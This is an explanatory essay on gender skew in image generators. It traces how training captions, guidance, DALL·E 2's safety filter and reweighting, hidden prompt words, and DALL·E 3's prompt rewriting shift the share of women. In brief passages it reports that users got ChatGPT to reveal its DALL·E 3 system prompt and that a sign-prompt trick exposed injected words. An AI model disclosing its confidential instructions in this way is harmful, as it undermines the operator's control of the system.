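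Captions also differ from prompts in subject matter. A caption containing the word "president" may be about the president of a cricket board or a business association, whereas the model generates a head of state when given the prompt "a photo of the face of a president". To find captions closer to the prompts, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. The captions it selected for "president" mostly came with pictures of world leaders.

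With both adjustments, about two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the prompts "the face of" (1.11 points) and "smiling" (3.06), but not for "a portrait photo" (8.72) or "at work" (4.05).

Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure makes the model look closer to its data than it is, because most of the captions state a gender and the model generated the stated gender about 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better guide to how closely the model reproduces its data.

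These results support a mechanism for the web-data half of Balestri's conjecture. Captions that mention gender mainly when it is unusual can produce a male skew even if nobody adds a male bias during tuning. The same captioning habit should produce extra women for nurses and receptionists, and Stable Diffusion almost always generated women for these jobs.

### Outputs that cross to the other gender

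The averages leave out every occupation that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the outputs, because amplification has no clear meaning there. These occupations are the most useful cases for the question of over-correction. Someone who saw only the training data and the outputs could easily mistake the reversal for a correction that overshot.

The table gives the share of women, in percent, for a few of the 62 occupations, along with the average over all of them.

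| Occupation | Training pictures | "Face" | "Portrait photo" | "Smiling" | "At work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Supervisor | 65.2 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Technician | 31.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Writer | 30.2 | 73.3 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 63.8 |
| Attorney | 29.2 | 42.8 | 9.4 | 43.1 | 65.1 |
| Average of 62 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 29.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

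Surgeons stand out because women were 30% of the surgeons in the training pictures, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women 82.5% of the time for two of the four prompts. An uncorrected model can therefore lean towards women for this job, so Gemini's 15 female surgeons in T2I-BiasBench are weak evidence of a correction.

Why the model does this is unclear. Surgeons often wear masks, so requiring a clear face may have removed many men from the count. The final rounds of training also used pictures that LAION had selected for visual appeal, while Seshadri and colleagues sampled from the wider collection. That selection favours pictures whose captions mention women, so it could have shifted some occupations towards women. It would not explain the change for supervisors, from 65% women to less than 20%.

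With the "face" prompt, eight occupations that leaned male in the data leaned female in the outputs, including athletes, bakers and researchers. Six shifted from female to male, including dentists and graphic designers. With this prompt, the model widened the gender differences between occupations, but the average share of women hardly changed, at 45.1% in the data and 44.7% in the outputs.

The word "portrait" made the whole set more male, lowering the average share of women to 29.2%. For attorneys, the share fell from 65.1% "at work" to 9.4% in a portrait photo. Two auditors using different templates on the same model could therefore report opposite skews for attorneys, which is also a reason to be careful with Balestri's results for "photorealistic" pictures.

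*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four Stable Diffusion releases with US labour statistics for 20 occupations and found that the models under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. This gap includes both the difference between the workforce and web pictures and the difference between web pictures and the models' outputs, so it doesn't show how far the outputs depart from the training data.

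### Predicting the skew word by word

Sixty-two occupations are a small sample of the words people put in prompts. Girrbach and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 2,600 words, including social roles such as "client" and "homeowner" as well as adjectives that describe people.

For each word, the researchers found the LAION-400M captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "a picture of a client", "a picture of a homeowner" and so on, until they had 100 pictures, each showing one person with a clear gender, or had made 500 attempts.

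The two shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80. R², the fraction of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP, measured by how closely it matched each word to pictures of men and of women, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test pictures.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as predicting 60 to 70% of gender bias from the data. The result shows that the data largely determine which words lean more female than others, but not whether the model's overall share of women matches the data or where its male skew comes from. A model that drew exactly half as many women as the data contained, for every word, would have an R² of 1 and a large male skew that the data did not have.

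The prediction is also rough for any single word. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is about 60% as large as the spread between words. If the prediction for an occupation is 40% women, the true figure could easily be above 50%.

Part of the remaining variation may arise because Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, while Girrbach and colleagues measured LAION-400M and assumed that words are used similarly in both. They also fitted curves instead of a straight line, but this raised R² by only one to three points.

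Some of the errors lean male, however. Many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion, and words that appear about equally with men and women tended to lean male in CLIP. This is some evidence of a male default beyond what the direct pairing of words and pictures would predict, at least for prompts of the form "a picture of a". Across the 62 occupations studied by Seshadri and colleagues, a comparable lean appeared only in prompts with "portrait".

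Girrbach and colleagues think indirect links are the most promising explanation for the rest. A model can associate a word with a gender because of the other words that tend to appear in captions with it. If captions about surgeons mention hospitals, and hospital pictures elsewhere mostly show female nurses, a model might draw surgeons as women even though its training pictures of surgeons mostly show men. The surgeon example is a guess, and Girrbach and colleagues leave measuring such links to later work. Their evidence is also correlational, since they did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether its pictures changed.

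### Do online images favour men?

Under Balestri's conjecture, a model that stays close to the web should skew male. The best support for that expectation is Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* study, *Online images amplify gender bias*.

In August 2020, researchers searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, from "physicist" to "neighbour", and saved the top 100 results for each. They hired 6,392 people to label the faces by gender, three to a face. The average category was 57% men, or 0.14 on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Searches from five other cities around the world gave similar results, as did tests on pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb.

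Men were also more common in the pictures than in the workforce. Across the 685 occupations that Guilbeault and colleagues could match to US labour statistics, men made up 54% of the workforce (a score of 0.08) and between 57 and 58% of the pictures (0.15).

Online images modestly favour men on average. Google's first 100 results are a ranked selection and LAION is a bulk collection, yet both give similar percentages of men. Men are about 55% of the clearly gendered figures in LAION-400M, and about 55% of the people in the average occupation that Seshadri and colleagues sampled.

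Categories vary widely around the average. Guilbeault and colleagues found that only 62% of the categories they compared with text leaned male. They also found that both male-leaning and female-leaning categories were more strongly gendered in pictures than in news text. A model that reproduced these pictures faithfully would draw mostly men for some words and mostly women for others, so we cannot predict a male skew from a model being "closer to web data" without knowing the prompt.

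Balestri's prompts named no occupation, and there is a more specific reason to expect such prompts to produce men. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to score how well different captions fitted photos of faces. The plain caption "a photo of a person" scored higher than captions that named a gender, race or age more often for white, male and middle-aged people than for others. CLIP had apparently learned to treat these traits as defaults that a caption need not mention. Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so it could inherit this default directly.

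Other image models may have learned something similar from the captions in their training data. That would fit GPT Image 1.5's results for "a human being" better than its results for "someone". To predict the results for "someone" from web data, a researcher would have to count the men and women in pictures whose captions contain that word.

The source of the web data also matters. *Data Matters Most* compares CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million private image-text pairs, with OpenCLIP, which was trained with the same objective on LAION. Enlarging the image and text networks reduced the gender skew in CLIP and increased it in OpenCLIP. Neither model generates images, but the result suggests that web datasets do not all have the same skew. OpenAI's and Google's datasets may differ from LAION, and from each other, in ways that outsiders cannot see.

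Web data can also explain why Gemini's figures look young, which might otherwise seem to be an effect of preference tuning. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* reports on a later *Nature* study of 1.4 million online images, which suggests that the web already shows women as younger than men across occupations and social roles. A model that drew more women for any reason would therefore probably draw younger people too.

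## DALL-E 2: a safety filter that made the images more male

The early versions of Stable Diffusion roughly show the skew that web data produces when nobody corrects for gender. But developers rarely train on everything they collect. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, after removing those that its safety filter marked as violent or sexual. In 2022 the company tested how this filter changed what a model learned, and found that the filter made some of the model's pictures more male.

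### Two models and one prompt

OpenAI trained a classifier for each kind of content it wanted to remove, using a few hundred pictures that contained it and a few hundred that didn't. Staff then labelled difficult cases to improve the classifiers. They set them to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if that also removed many harmless pictures, because adding pictures later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

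To check the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, the image model that preceded DALL·E 2, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generated less explicit content, as intended, but it also sometimes generated more men and fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more men than women, which OpenAI attributes mostly to the training data, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

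Outsiders cannot repeat this test with the small filtered model described in *GLIDE* (2021), despite its similar name. OpenAI removed all pictures of people from that model's training data, so it could not draw a chief executive of either gender.

OpenAI then measured the filter's effect on the data by comparing how often words appeared in the pictures' captions before and after filtering, though the filter itself used only the pictures. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

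These cuts are smaller than they may sound. Suppose that 100 captions mention a woman and 100 mention a man. After filtering, 86 and 94 remain, so the share of women is

86 / (86 + 94) = 47.8%.

If women were 30% of the chief executives in the data, the same cuts would reduce their share to 28.2%. Neither change is nearly large enough to remove women from the results, so the keyword counts confirm the direction of the effect but do not explain its size.

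OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filter removed more pictures of women. One is the sexualised pictures mentioned earlier. The other is that the classifiers may be biased, because of how OpenAI either defined the categories or built the classifiers. The two reasons are hard to separate. Most of the removed pictures broke no rule, so mistakes may account for much of the imbalance, but a swimwear advertisement can also be sexualised without breaking a rule.

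Evidence from other filters makes biased classifiers a plausible cause. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers for sexual and other "not safe for work" content on 11,106 harmless web pictures of people. The table gives the percentage of these pictures that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Pictures of women | Pictures of men |
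|---|---|---|
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. When Leu and colleagues examined which parts of a picture had triggered CLIP-classifier, they mostly found faces, especially women's. In one picture, the classifier reacted to a woman's face even though a man wearing much less stood beside her.

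OpenAI built its own classifiers, so these error rates may not apply to them. But even the mistakes of CLIP-classifier, the most lopsided of the three, would only lower the share of women from 50% to about 45%. Something else must explain why almost none of the filtered model's chief executives were women.

### How a small cut could grow

Guidance is one possible cause, because it exaggerates the features that distinguish pictures matching the prompt from other pictures. *GLIDE* reports that guidance amplified the model's biases, but its examples come from a version trained without pictures of people. That version drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".

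A rough formula shows how much guidance could add. Let the odds be the number of women divided by the number of men, and let λ be the guidance scale, as before. If all pictures of one gender are treated as alike, then

odds with guidance = odds without a prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds without a prompt)^λ.

Suppose that the filter multiplies the odds by 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91, for every kind of picture. This factor cancels out inside the brackets, so the final odds are also multiplied by 0.91. Guidance magnifies the cut only if it is concentrated on pictures that match the prompt. If the filter removed women only from pictures of chief executives, the final odds would be multiplied by (0.86/0.94)^λ. That is about 0.77 with λ = 3, the scale OpenAI used when people rated GLIDE's pictures.

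The next table applies this to two possible starting points, because OpenAI doesn't say what share of the chief executives in the unfiltered model's images were women.

| Pictures removed by the filter | Share of women, starting from 30% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of women and 6% of men, in all pictures | 28.2% | 13.9% |
| 14% of women and 6% of men, only among chief executives | 24.7% | 11.9% |
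| 18.5% of women and 0.7% of men, only among chief executives | 19.1% | 8.9% |

If the unfiltered model drew 30% women, even the last case leaves too many women to fit OpenAI's description. If it drew 15%, the last case leaves about one woman in every eleven pictures, which someone looking at a page of results could fairly call almost all men. The puzzle may therefore come partly from the wording, because "more men than women" covers any majority, from slight to very large. OpenAI also doesn't say how many pictures it generated, so chance may have contributed.

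Experiments on newer models confirm that guidance can strongly affect gender. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated images of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scales, although nothing else about the model changed.

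A higher guidance scale also increased the share of the majority gender more often in occupations where most US workers are men. Kim and colleagues compared a low and a high scale across 25 occupations, with four prompt phrasings for each. In FLUX.2, the higher scale increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases where men are the workforce majority, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases where women are. The gap was small in Stable Diffusion 3, at 75.0% for men and 70.8% for women.

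According to Kim and colleagues, a model can draw more men because it leans female when it has no prompt. Both models have this lean, and guidance pushes each picture away from what the model would draw without a prompt. An occupation with fewer women than this default therefore becomes more male as the guidance scale rises, even if women are a slight majority in it. In FLUX.2 the dividing line was about 63% women. When Kim and colleagues shifted the no-prompt default towards men, the line moved to 50% and the difference between the genders shrank.

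None of this shows what happened inside GLIDE. Both of OpenAI's models probably used guidance, so guidance matters only if the filter affected pictures of chief executives more than other pictures. OpenAI could have checked this by counting the men and women in pictures captioned "CEO" before and after filtering, but it reports only general counts for "woman" and "man".

### Giving the remaining pictures more weight

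OpenAI's remedy was to reweight the pictures. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the only correction needed is to count every dog picture twice. Real pictures don't fall into two clear groups, and OpenAI did not want to list by hand every feature that the filter might have affected, so it trained another classifier to estimate the correction for each picture.

The procedure has three steps. First, OpenAI drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets. It then trained the classifier to guess which dataset a picture came from, which gives a probability written P(unfiltered | image). Finally, it turned that probability into a weight:

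weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the probability for the filtered data is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Pictures like this one are four times as common in the unfiltered sample as in the filtered one, so each one that survived the filter counts four times. Pictures with a probability of 0.5 are equally common in both samples and get a weight of 1.

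In the cats and dogs example, dogs are half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones. A dog picture therefore has a 0.6 probability of being from the unfiltered set, and the formula gives it a weight of 1.5. A cat picture gets 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

A classifier that learned exactly which pictures the filter removes would give all the surviving pictures the same weight, because they had all passed, and so leave the imbalance as it was. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad types of picture that the filter tended to remove but could not predict whether a particular one would pass. The harmless pictures of women that survived could then be given more weight to make up for similar ones that the filter had removed.

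OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had found a bias, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's. OpenAI gives no percentages for this comparison either, but the result strengthens the case that the filter caused the change, because removing pictures made the output more male and restoring the proportions largely reversed that.

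The keyword counts improved too. Compared with the unfiltered data, one of the two words fell by about 1% and the other rose by about 1%. It is unclear which word fell, because OpenAI first reports reductions of 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man", then repeats those figures beside the new ones with the words switched but the numbers in their original order. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* assigns the decrease to "woman" and the increase to "man".

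It makes little difference which reading is right. If women and men started with equal mentions, the share of women would be 49.5% on The Decoder's reading and 50.5% on the other. If the target was to match the unfiltered data, the second would be an over-correction, but only by half a percentage point. OpenAI also cautions that the counts are only a proxy for the filter's effect, and that the weights improved the results for most but not all of the keywords it checked.

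### Male skews that come from safety work

A male skew, like a female one, can be a side effect of an intervention. In the GLIDE experiment, the model trained on uncurated data drew more women than the one trained on data OpenAI had filtered for safety, which drew almost none for "a ceo". Balestri treats GPT Image 1.5's male skew as a sign that the model stays close to uncurated web data, but this does not follow, because an intervention could also have produced the skew.

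A filter may not have caused the skew in GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI had known since 2022 that filters could skew gender, and partly for that reason it used looser broad filters for DALL·E 3. A filter with GLIDE's keyword effects would also, by itself, produce far fewer men than the 99.2% Balestri found for "a human being". The contribution of filters to the skew in recent models is unknown because OpenAI has not published how they affect the numbers of men and women.

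Even LAION-400M was filtered, using a method that Leu and colleagues describe as similar to CLIP-distance. At the false-alarm rates they measured for CLIP-distance, a dataset that started with 50% women would end with 49.6%, so wrongly removed pictures explain little of LAION-400M's male lean. Removing pictures that really were sexual may have added to it.

Newer filters may not all favour the same gender. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared older classifiers with vision-language models that explain their decisions in words, using the same annotated web pictures as Leu and colleagues. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. A developer could therefore unintentionally raise the share of women by replacing one filter with another.

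Developers can also make a trained model unlearn sexual content. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, found that some methods for this increased existing biases by up to six times, because they retrained the model on synthetic pictures that were themselves biased. As with the GLIDE filter, safety work unintentionally changed who appeared in the pictures.

### The hidden words of July 2022

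Reweighting left DALL·E 2 with the skew of the unfiltered data, which for the prompt "a ceo" meant mostly men. On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a separate technique meant to make images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level" on prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* gives "CEO" as the example.

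In an internal evaluation by OpenAI, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. We can infer little about gender from this figure, because users may have been responding mainly to race and OpenAI didn't report the shares of men and women. We also don't know the starting point. A 12-fold increase could be a rise from 2% of users to 24%, or from 8% to 96%.

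The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, but users found out the same day. Andy Baio typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "female". Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells* that Baio concluded OpenAI was adding such words to the end of some prompts. Because his prompt stopped just before the text of the sign, the added word became that text.

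New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. A request for a person holding a sign "that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A pixel-art version produced a woman with the word "FEMALE", and a request for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". The last example suggests that the technique also added men, rather than pushing every prompt towards women. Users chose which pictures to share, so these examples can't show how often each word appeared.

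An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that if a prompt described a generic person, the system made DALL·E 2 add a race and a gender, "with weights based on the world's population". For gender, this is an unusually clear target of nearly equal shares.

With that target, a simple calculation shows what the technique could do. Let p0 be the share of women before the change, and f the fraction of prompts that receive a gender word. If half of those words are female and the model obeys them, the new share is

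p1 = (1 − f) × p0 + f × 50%.

If a model draws 10% women for "CEO", adding "male" or "female" with equal odds to half of the prompts raises the share to 30%, and adding one to all of them raises it to 50%. The result always lies between the old share and 50%, so the technique cannot turn a male majority into a female one if it works as described. That would require odds that favour women, or an image model that follows "female" more reliably than "male". Even with equal odds, though, the technique could show a higher share of women than the real workforce has in jobs such as firefighting.

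Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI changed the user's prompt and left the model as it was. They point out that someone who compared pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen a real improvement, and might have concluded that OpenAI had corrected what the model had learned. People could make the same mistake with any product that rewrites prompts without showing them the change. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to DALL·E 2 for the magazine's own tests.

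## DALL-E 3: a female skew that preceded the diversity tuning

OpenAI secretly added words to DALL·E 2's prompts partly because its pictures showed too few women in jobs such as chief executive. The company reported the opposite problem with DALL·E 3, after a small group of users tried an early version in 2023 and the people in their pictures were mainly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned the system to vary the people it depicts. The female skew came before this tuning, whereas over-correction requires a male skew before the tuning and a female one after it.

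### The pictures from the trial

OpenAI described the trial, in which people used the model through ChatGPT or the chat platform Discord, in the model's system card of October 2023. OpenAI says that the model depicts people as white, female and youthful by default, a bias that resembles DALL·E 2's. In response, it tuned how ChatGPT rewrites users' requests so that the prompts would describe more varied people.

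Because DALL·E 3's images skewed female before the diversity tuning, making them more varied by gender meant showing more men. If the model still drew mostly women after launch, the tuning corrected too little rather than too much.

That reasoning assumes the trial pictures show what the model drew when nobody stated a gender, which may not be true. If the trial users often asked for women, their pictures would mostly show women whatever the model's default was. OpenAI also counted each attribute only once per picture, so a picture of nine men and one woman would apparently add one to the count for each gender. ChatGPT was also already rewriting requests during the trial. OpenAI illustrates the tuning with the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian", which ChatGPT expanded into detailed scenes both before and after the tuning. Some of the women in the trial pictures may therefore have come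 from ChatGPT's wording and not from the image model.

The image model had also been corrected. OpenAI had already loosened its broad safety filters, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful content. If the model would have drawn mostly men with the old filters but drew mostly women with the new ones, loosening the filters was an over-correction. But the change would need to have had a large effect. Judging by keyword counts, DALL·E 2's filter would have cut women's share of an even split by only about two percentage points, although its effect on pictures of chief executives looked larger. OpenAI has not published a comparison of DALL·E 3 with the old and new filters.

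Another safety measure may have had the opposite effect. OpenAI noticed that early versions sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, particularly pictures of women. At launch, when a classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system reran the prompt and steered the new picture away from the flagged content. OpenAI does not report whether this changed the gender of the figures.

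### How the rewriting worked

When a user asked ChatGPT for an image, GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI tuned this step through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the language model receives before the user's message. Users got ChatGPT to reveal these instructions, and the text appears in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI has not officially confirmed the text, but users on different accounts got the same wording, so ChatGPT probably did not invent it.

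By default, GPT-4 had to write four prompts for each request and make them as diverse as possible. It had to directly state each person's descent and gender. For jobs, the rule was that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race". Its choices had to be grounded in reality, but some could be "insightful or unique".

These rules do not set the probability that a person is shown as a man or a woman. Users of OpenAI's developer forum quoted another version in the thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, which required GPT-4 to give all descents equal probability but had no such rule for gender. OpenAI had named the world's population as its target for DALL·E 2, but for DALL·E 3 it says only that its choices may not match the make-up of any particular culture or region. The published rules would therefore allow a rewriter to make eight in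 ten surgeons women.

OpenAI's API also rewrote DALL·E 3 prompts and returned the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". One forum user asked for a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt described Kate as Caucasian and her friends as two boys and two girls, each of a different ethnicity.

ChatGPT and the API could produce different shares of women even with the same instructions. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote four prompts together, so it could include two men and two women. A researcher who sends "a surgeon" to the API 50 times gets 50 separate rewrites, each made without access to the others, so the rewriter cannot balance a run of women with men. Even a mild bias towards female surgeons may then produce a woman nearly every time.

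OpenAI found that early versions of the rewriting went too far, a problem it calls over-grounding. GPT-4 sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to non-human things. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings. In other cases, the chat context could switch off the diversity instructions. OpenAI's example is a request for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people".

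OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well they followed its guidelines for rewriting prompts. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Passing the tuned prompts through a second language model raised the score to between 75 and 77, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. Although the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, they suggest that the tuning at launch made a modest difference.

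### What rewriting can do to the share of women

The calculation for DALL·E 2 assumed that the hidden words were "male" and "female" with equal odds. For DALL·E 3 the odds are unknown, so they need a symbol of their own. Let a be the share of prompts in which the rewriter names a gender, and q the share of those in which it names a woman. Let p0 be the share of women that the image model draws when the prompt leaves gender open. If the model obeys the gender words, the share of women in the output is

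p = a × q + (1 − a) × p0.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what it takes to get a female majority:

p − ½ = a × (q − ½) + (1 − a) × (p0 − ½).

If q is one half, the first term disappears, so p stays on the same side of one half as p0, as it did for DALL·E 2. The output can have a female majority only if q or p0 is above one half.

| Prompts given a gender (a) | Women among these (q) | Women without a gender word (p0) | Women in the output (p) |
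|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 80% |

The first row matches OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3, in which the default skew towards women shrank but did not disappear. The last two rows would be over-corrections if the target were equal shares.

DALL·E 3 mostly followed the gender stated in the rewritten prompts. Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, cites an earlier study of 640 pictures of librarians and curators. The rewritten prompt stated a gender for 79 of them, and DALL·E 3 departed from it in only five (6.3%). It was much less reliable about age, and sometimes kept its youthful default when the prompt asked for someone older. Of 58 curators whom the prompts described as middle-aged, 19 looked younger than 30.

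Few people have measured q. OpenAI measured internally how often the rewriting added each gender but did not publish the results. Soon after the launch, Jun asked ChatGPT for "An image of a person" in six languages and collected 120 rewritten prompts (*Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*). Of these, 40% described a woman, 35% a man and the rest neither. So a is 0.75 and q is about 0.53, which is indistinguishable from even odds in a sample of this size. At those rates, between 40% and 65% of the pictures would show women, whatever the image model drew by default.

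Jun also found that the rewriter added its own stereotypes. Across prompts for a person, a man and a woman, 35% of the rewrites that described a female figure called her young, and only 8% called her middle-aged. The ages given for men varied more. Even after tuning meant to counter young, white and female pictures, the rewritten prompts still described young women quite often.

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) analysed the API's revised prompts for five everyday activities and 206 nationalities. "Man" and "woman" were among the words the rewriter added most often, with "man" slightly ahead. This ranking is a poor guide to q because one of the activities was a couple cooking, which would usually add both words. The study also links the rewriter's words to the pictures, since "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised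 prompts behind pictures of traditional dress, compared with 16.6% of the others.

### More women in 28 of 30 professions

The best-known case for over-correction in DALL·E 3 comes from Hammad and Sowah. They gave four models 30 short prompts, nearly all just the name of a profession, such as "a Doctor". They generated 50 pictures per prompt with each model and labelled the gender by hand. They posted the study in September 2025 but ran it while Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people, which dates the experiment to 2024.

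Through the API, DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. The other models usually drew mostly men for high-status jobs. The table gives the share of women for three of them.

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Emu (Meta) | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 82% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| CEO | 78% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Scientist | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |

DALL·E 3's skew varied by job. For drivers, architects and chemical engineers, its results did not differ significantly from an even split. But for some jobs, the gender split in its images was very far from that of the real workforce. Women made up 73% of the pilots it generated, compared with 5.8% of real pilots in the survey that Hammad and Sowah cite.

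Hammad and Sowah ask whether DALL·E 3 is "over-correcting" and suggest that OpenAI may be "overdoing" its attempts to remove bias. Their evidence is that the API revised every prompt. It rewrote "A Doctor" to describe a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added a request to leave the prompt alone, the API rewrote it to describe a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

These two revised prompts prove that an intervention on gender took place, which Balestri's audit of Gemini could not prove. One describes a woman and the other a man, so they do not show which gender the intervention made more common. The API returned a revised prompt with each picture, so counting "woman" and "man" in about 1,500 of them would have given both a and q. Hammad and Sowah do not report such a count.

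The formula narrows the possibilities, though. If the rewriter chose between women and men with even odds, it could have named a gender in at most 36% of the prompts to reach 82% women for surgeons, and at that limit the image model would have had to draw only women for the rest. If it named a gender in 75% of them, as in Jun's count, q would have to be at least 76%. Both of the published "doctor" rewrites name a gender, so it is more likely that the rewriter favoured women for these jobs.

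Even so, this would be over-correction only if DALL·E 3 drew mostly male surgeons without the rewriting. Hammad and Sowah infer a reversal by comparing DALL·E 3 with the Stable Diffusion models, which have different training data. If DALL·E 3's default for surgeons was already female, as OpenAI says it was for people in general, the rewriting may have added to that skew or barely changed it.

*Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a study of critical care medicine, also found a female skew in DALL·E 3. Women made up 78.3% of the adult critical care physicians the model drew, compared with 27.3% of the attending physicians in US data. Midjourney drew 9.3% women and Stable Diffusion 3 drew 19.7%.

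### One person or two

*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) found a similar skew in pictures of one person but not in pictures of two.

The study used 20 jobs that people associate with men and 20 that people associate with women. Human raters labeled the gender of the figure in three single-person pictures per job. The score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that contradict it. DALL·E 3 scored −30 on the male-typed jobs, which means 35% of the figures were men and 65% were women. It scored +50 on the female-typed jobs, which means 75% were women. About 70% of all the single figures were therefore women.

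Wan and Chang then asked for pairs, with one person from each list, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. The share of women fell from 65% to 25% in the male-typed jobs and stayed at about 73% in the female-typed jobs. Two of the three CEOs that DALL·E 3 drew alone were women, but only 30% of the CEOs in pairs were.

Across both lists, about 49% of the people in the pairs were women. This near-even split suggests how the stereotypes could return while the rewriting was still active. A rewriter that must state both people's genders and make the people varied can follow both rules by writing one man and one woman. The language model's associations would then determine which of them gets which job. Confirming this would require seeing the rewritten prompts for the pairs.

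Wan and Chang also produced an overshoot by adding a clause to the prompt saying that the people could hold either job "irrespective of their gender". For pairs with a senior and a junior role in the same field, the score went from 19 to −11, which means the share of figures matching the stereotype of senior men and junior women fell from about 59% to 44%. If the target is an even split, this is over-correction in the link between gender and rank, though not necessarily in the overall share of women. For the most stereotyped occupations, the same kind of clause lowered the score from 92 to 26, which is still short of an even split.

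A general instruction includes no information about how skewed the pictures are. When Wan and Chang had a second model inspect the finished pictures and suggest changes, the scores came much closer to zero, at 2 for occupations and 5 for rank. DALL·E 3's rewriter had no such feedback on gender.

### Mechanics, criminals and the corrupt

In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues made 2,800 pictures through the API, 100 for each of 28 prompts about jobs, activities and personal traits. Women made up 51.6% of the figures, but this near-even average combines prompts with opposite skews.

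DALL·E 3 drew 93.9% of criminals, 94.8% of unethical people and every corrupt person as men. Excluding the prompts for "criminal", "corrupt", "dishonest" and "unethical", women averaged about 59% of the people it drew. They made up 75.8% of the people in corporate meetings.

A rewriter that assigned gender by a coin toss could not produce 100% men for "corrupt", so DALL-E 3's rewriter must have written "man" almost every time or left the gender out. Cordero and colleagues suggest that guardrails keep the model from producing the most negative depictions of groups that already face bias. The published instructions do forbid offensive imagery, and a language model might apply that rule by not making a corrupt person a woman. The image model could also have learned to associate corruption with men from its training data.

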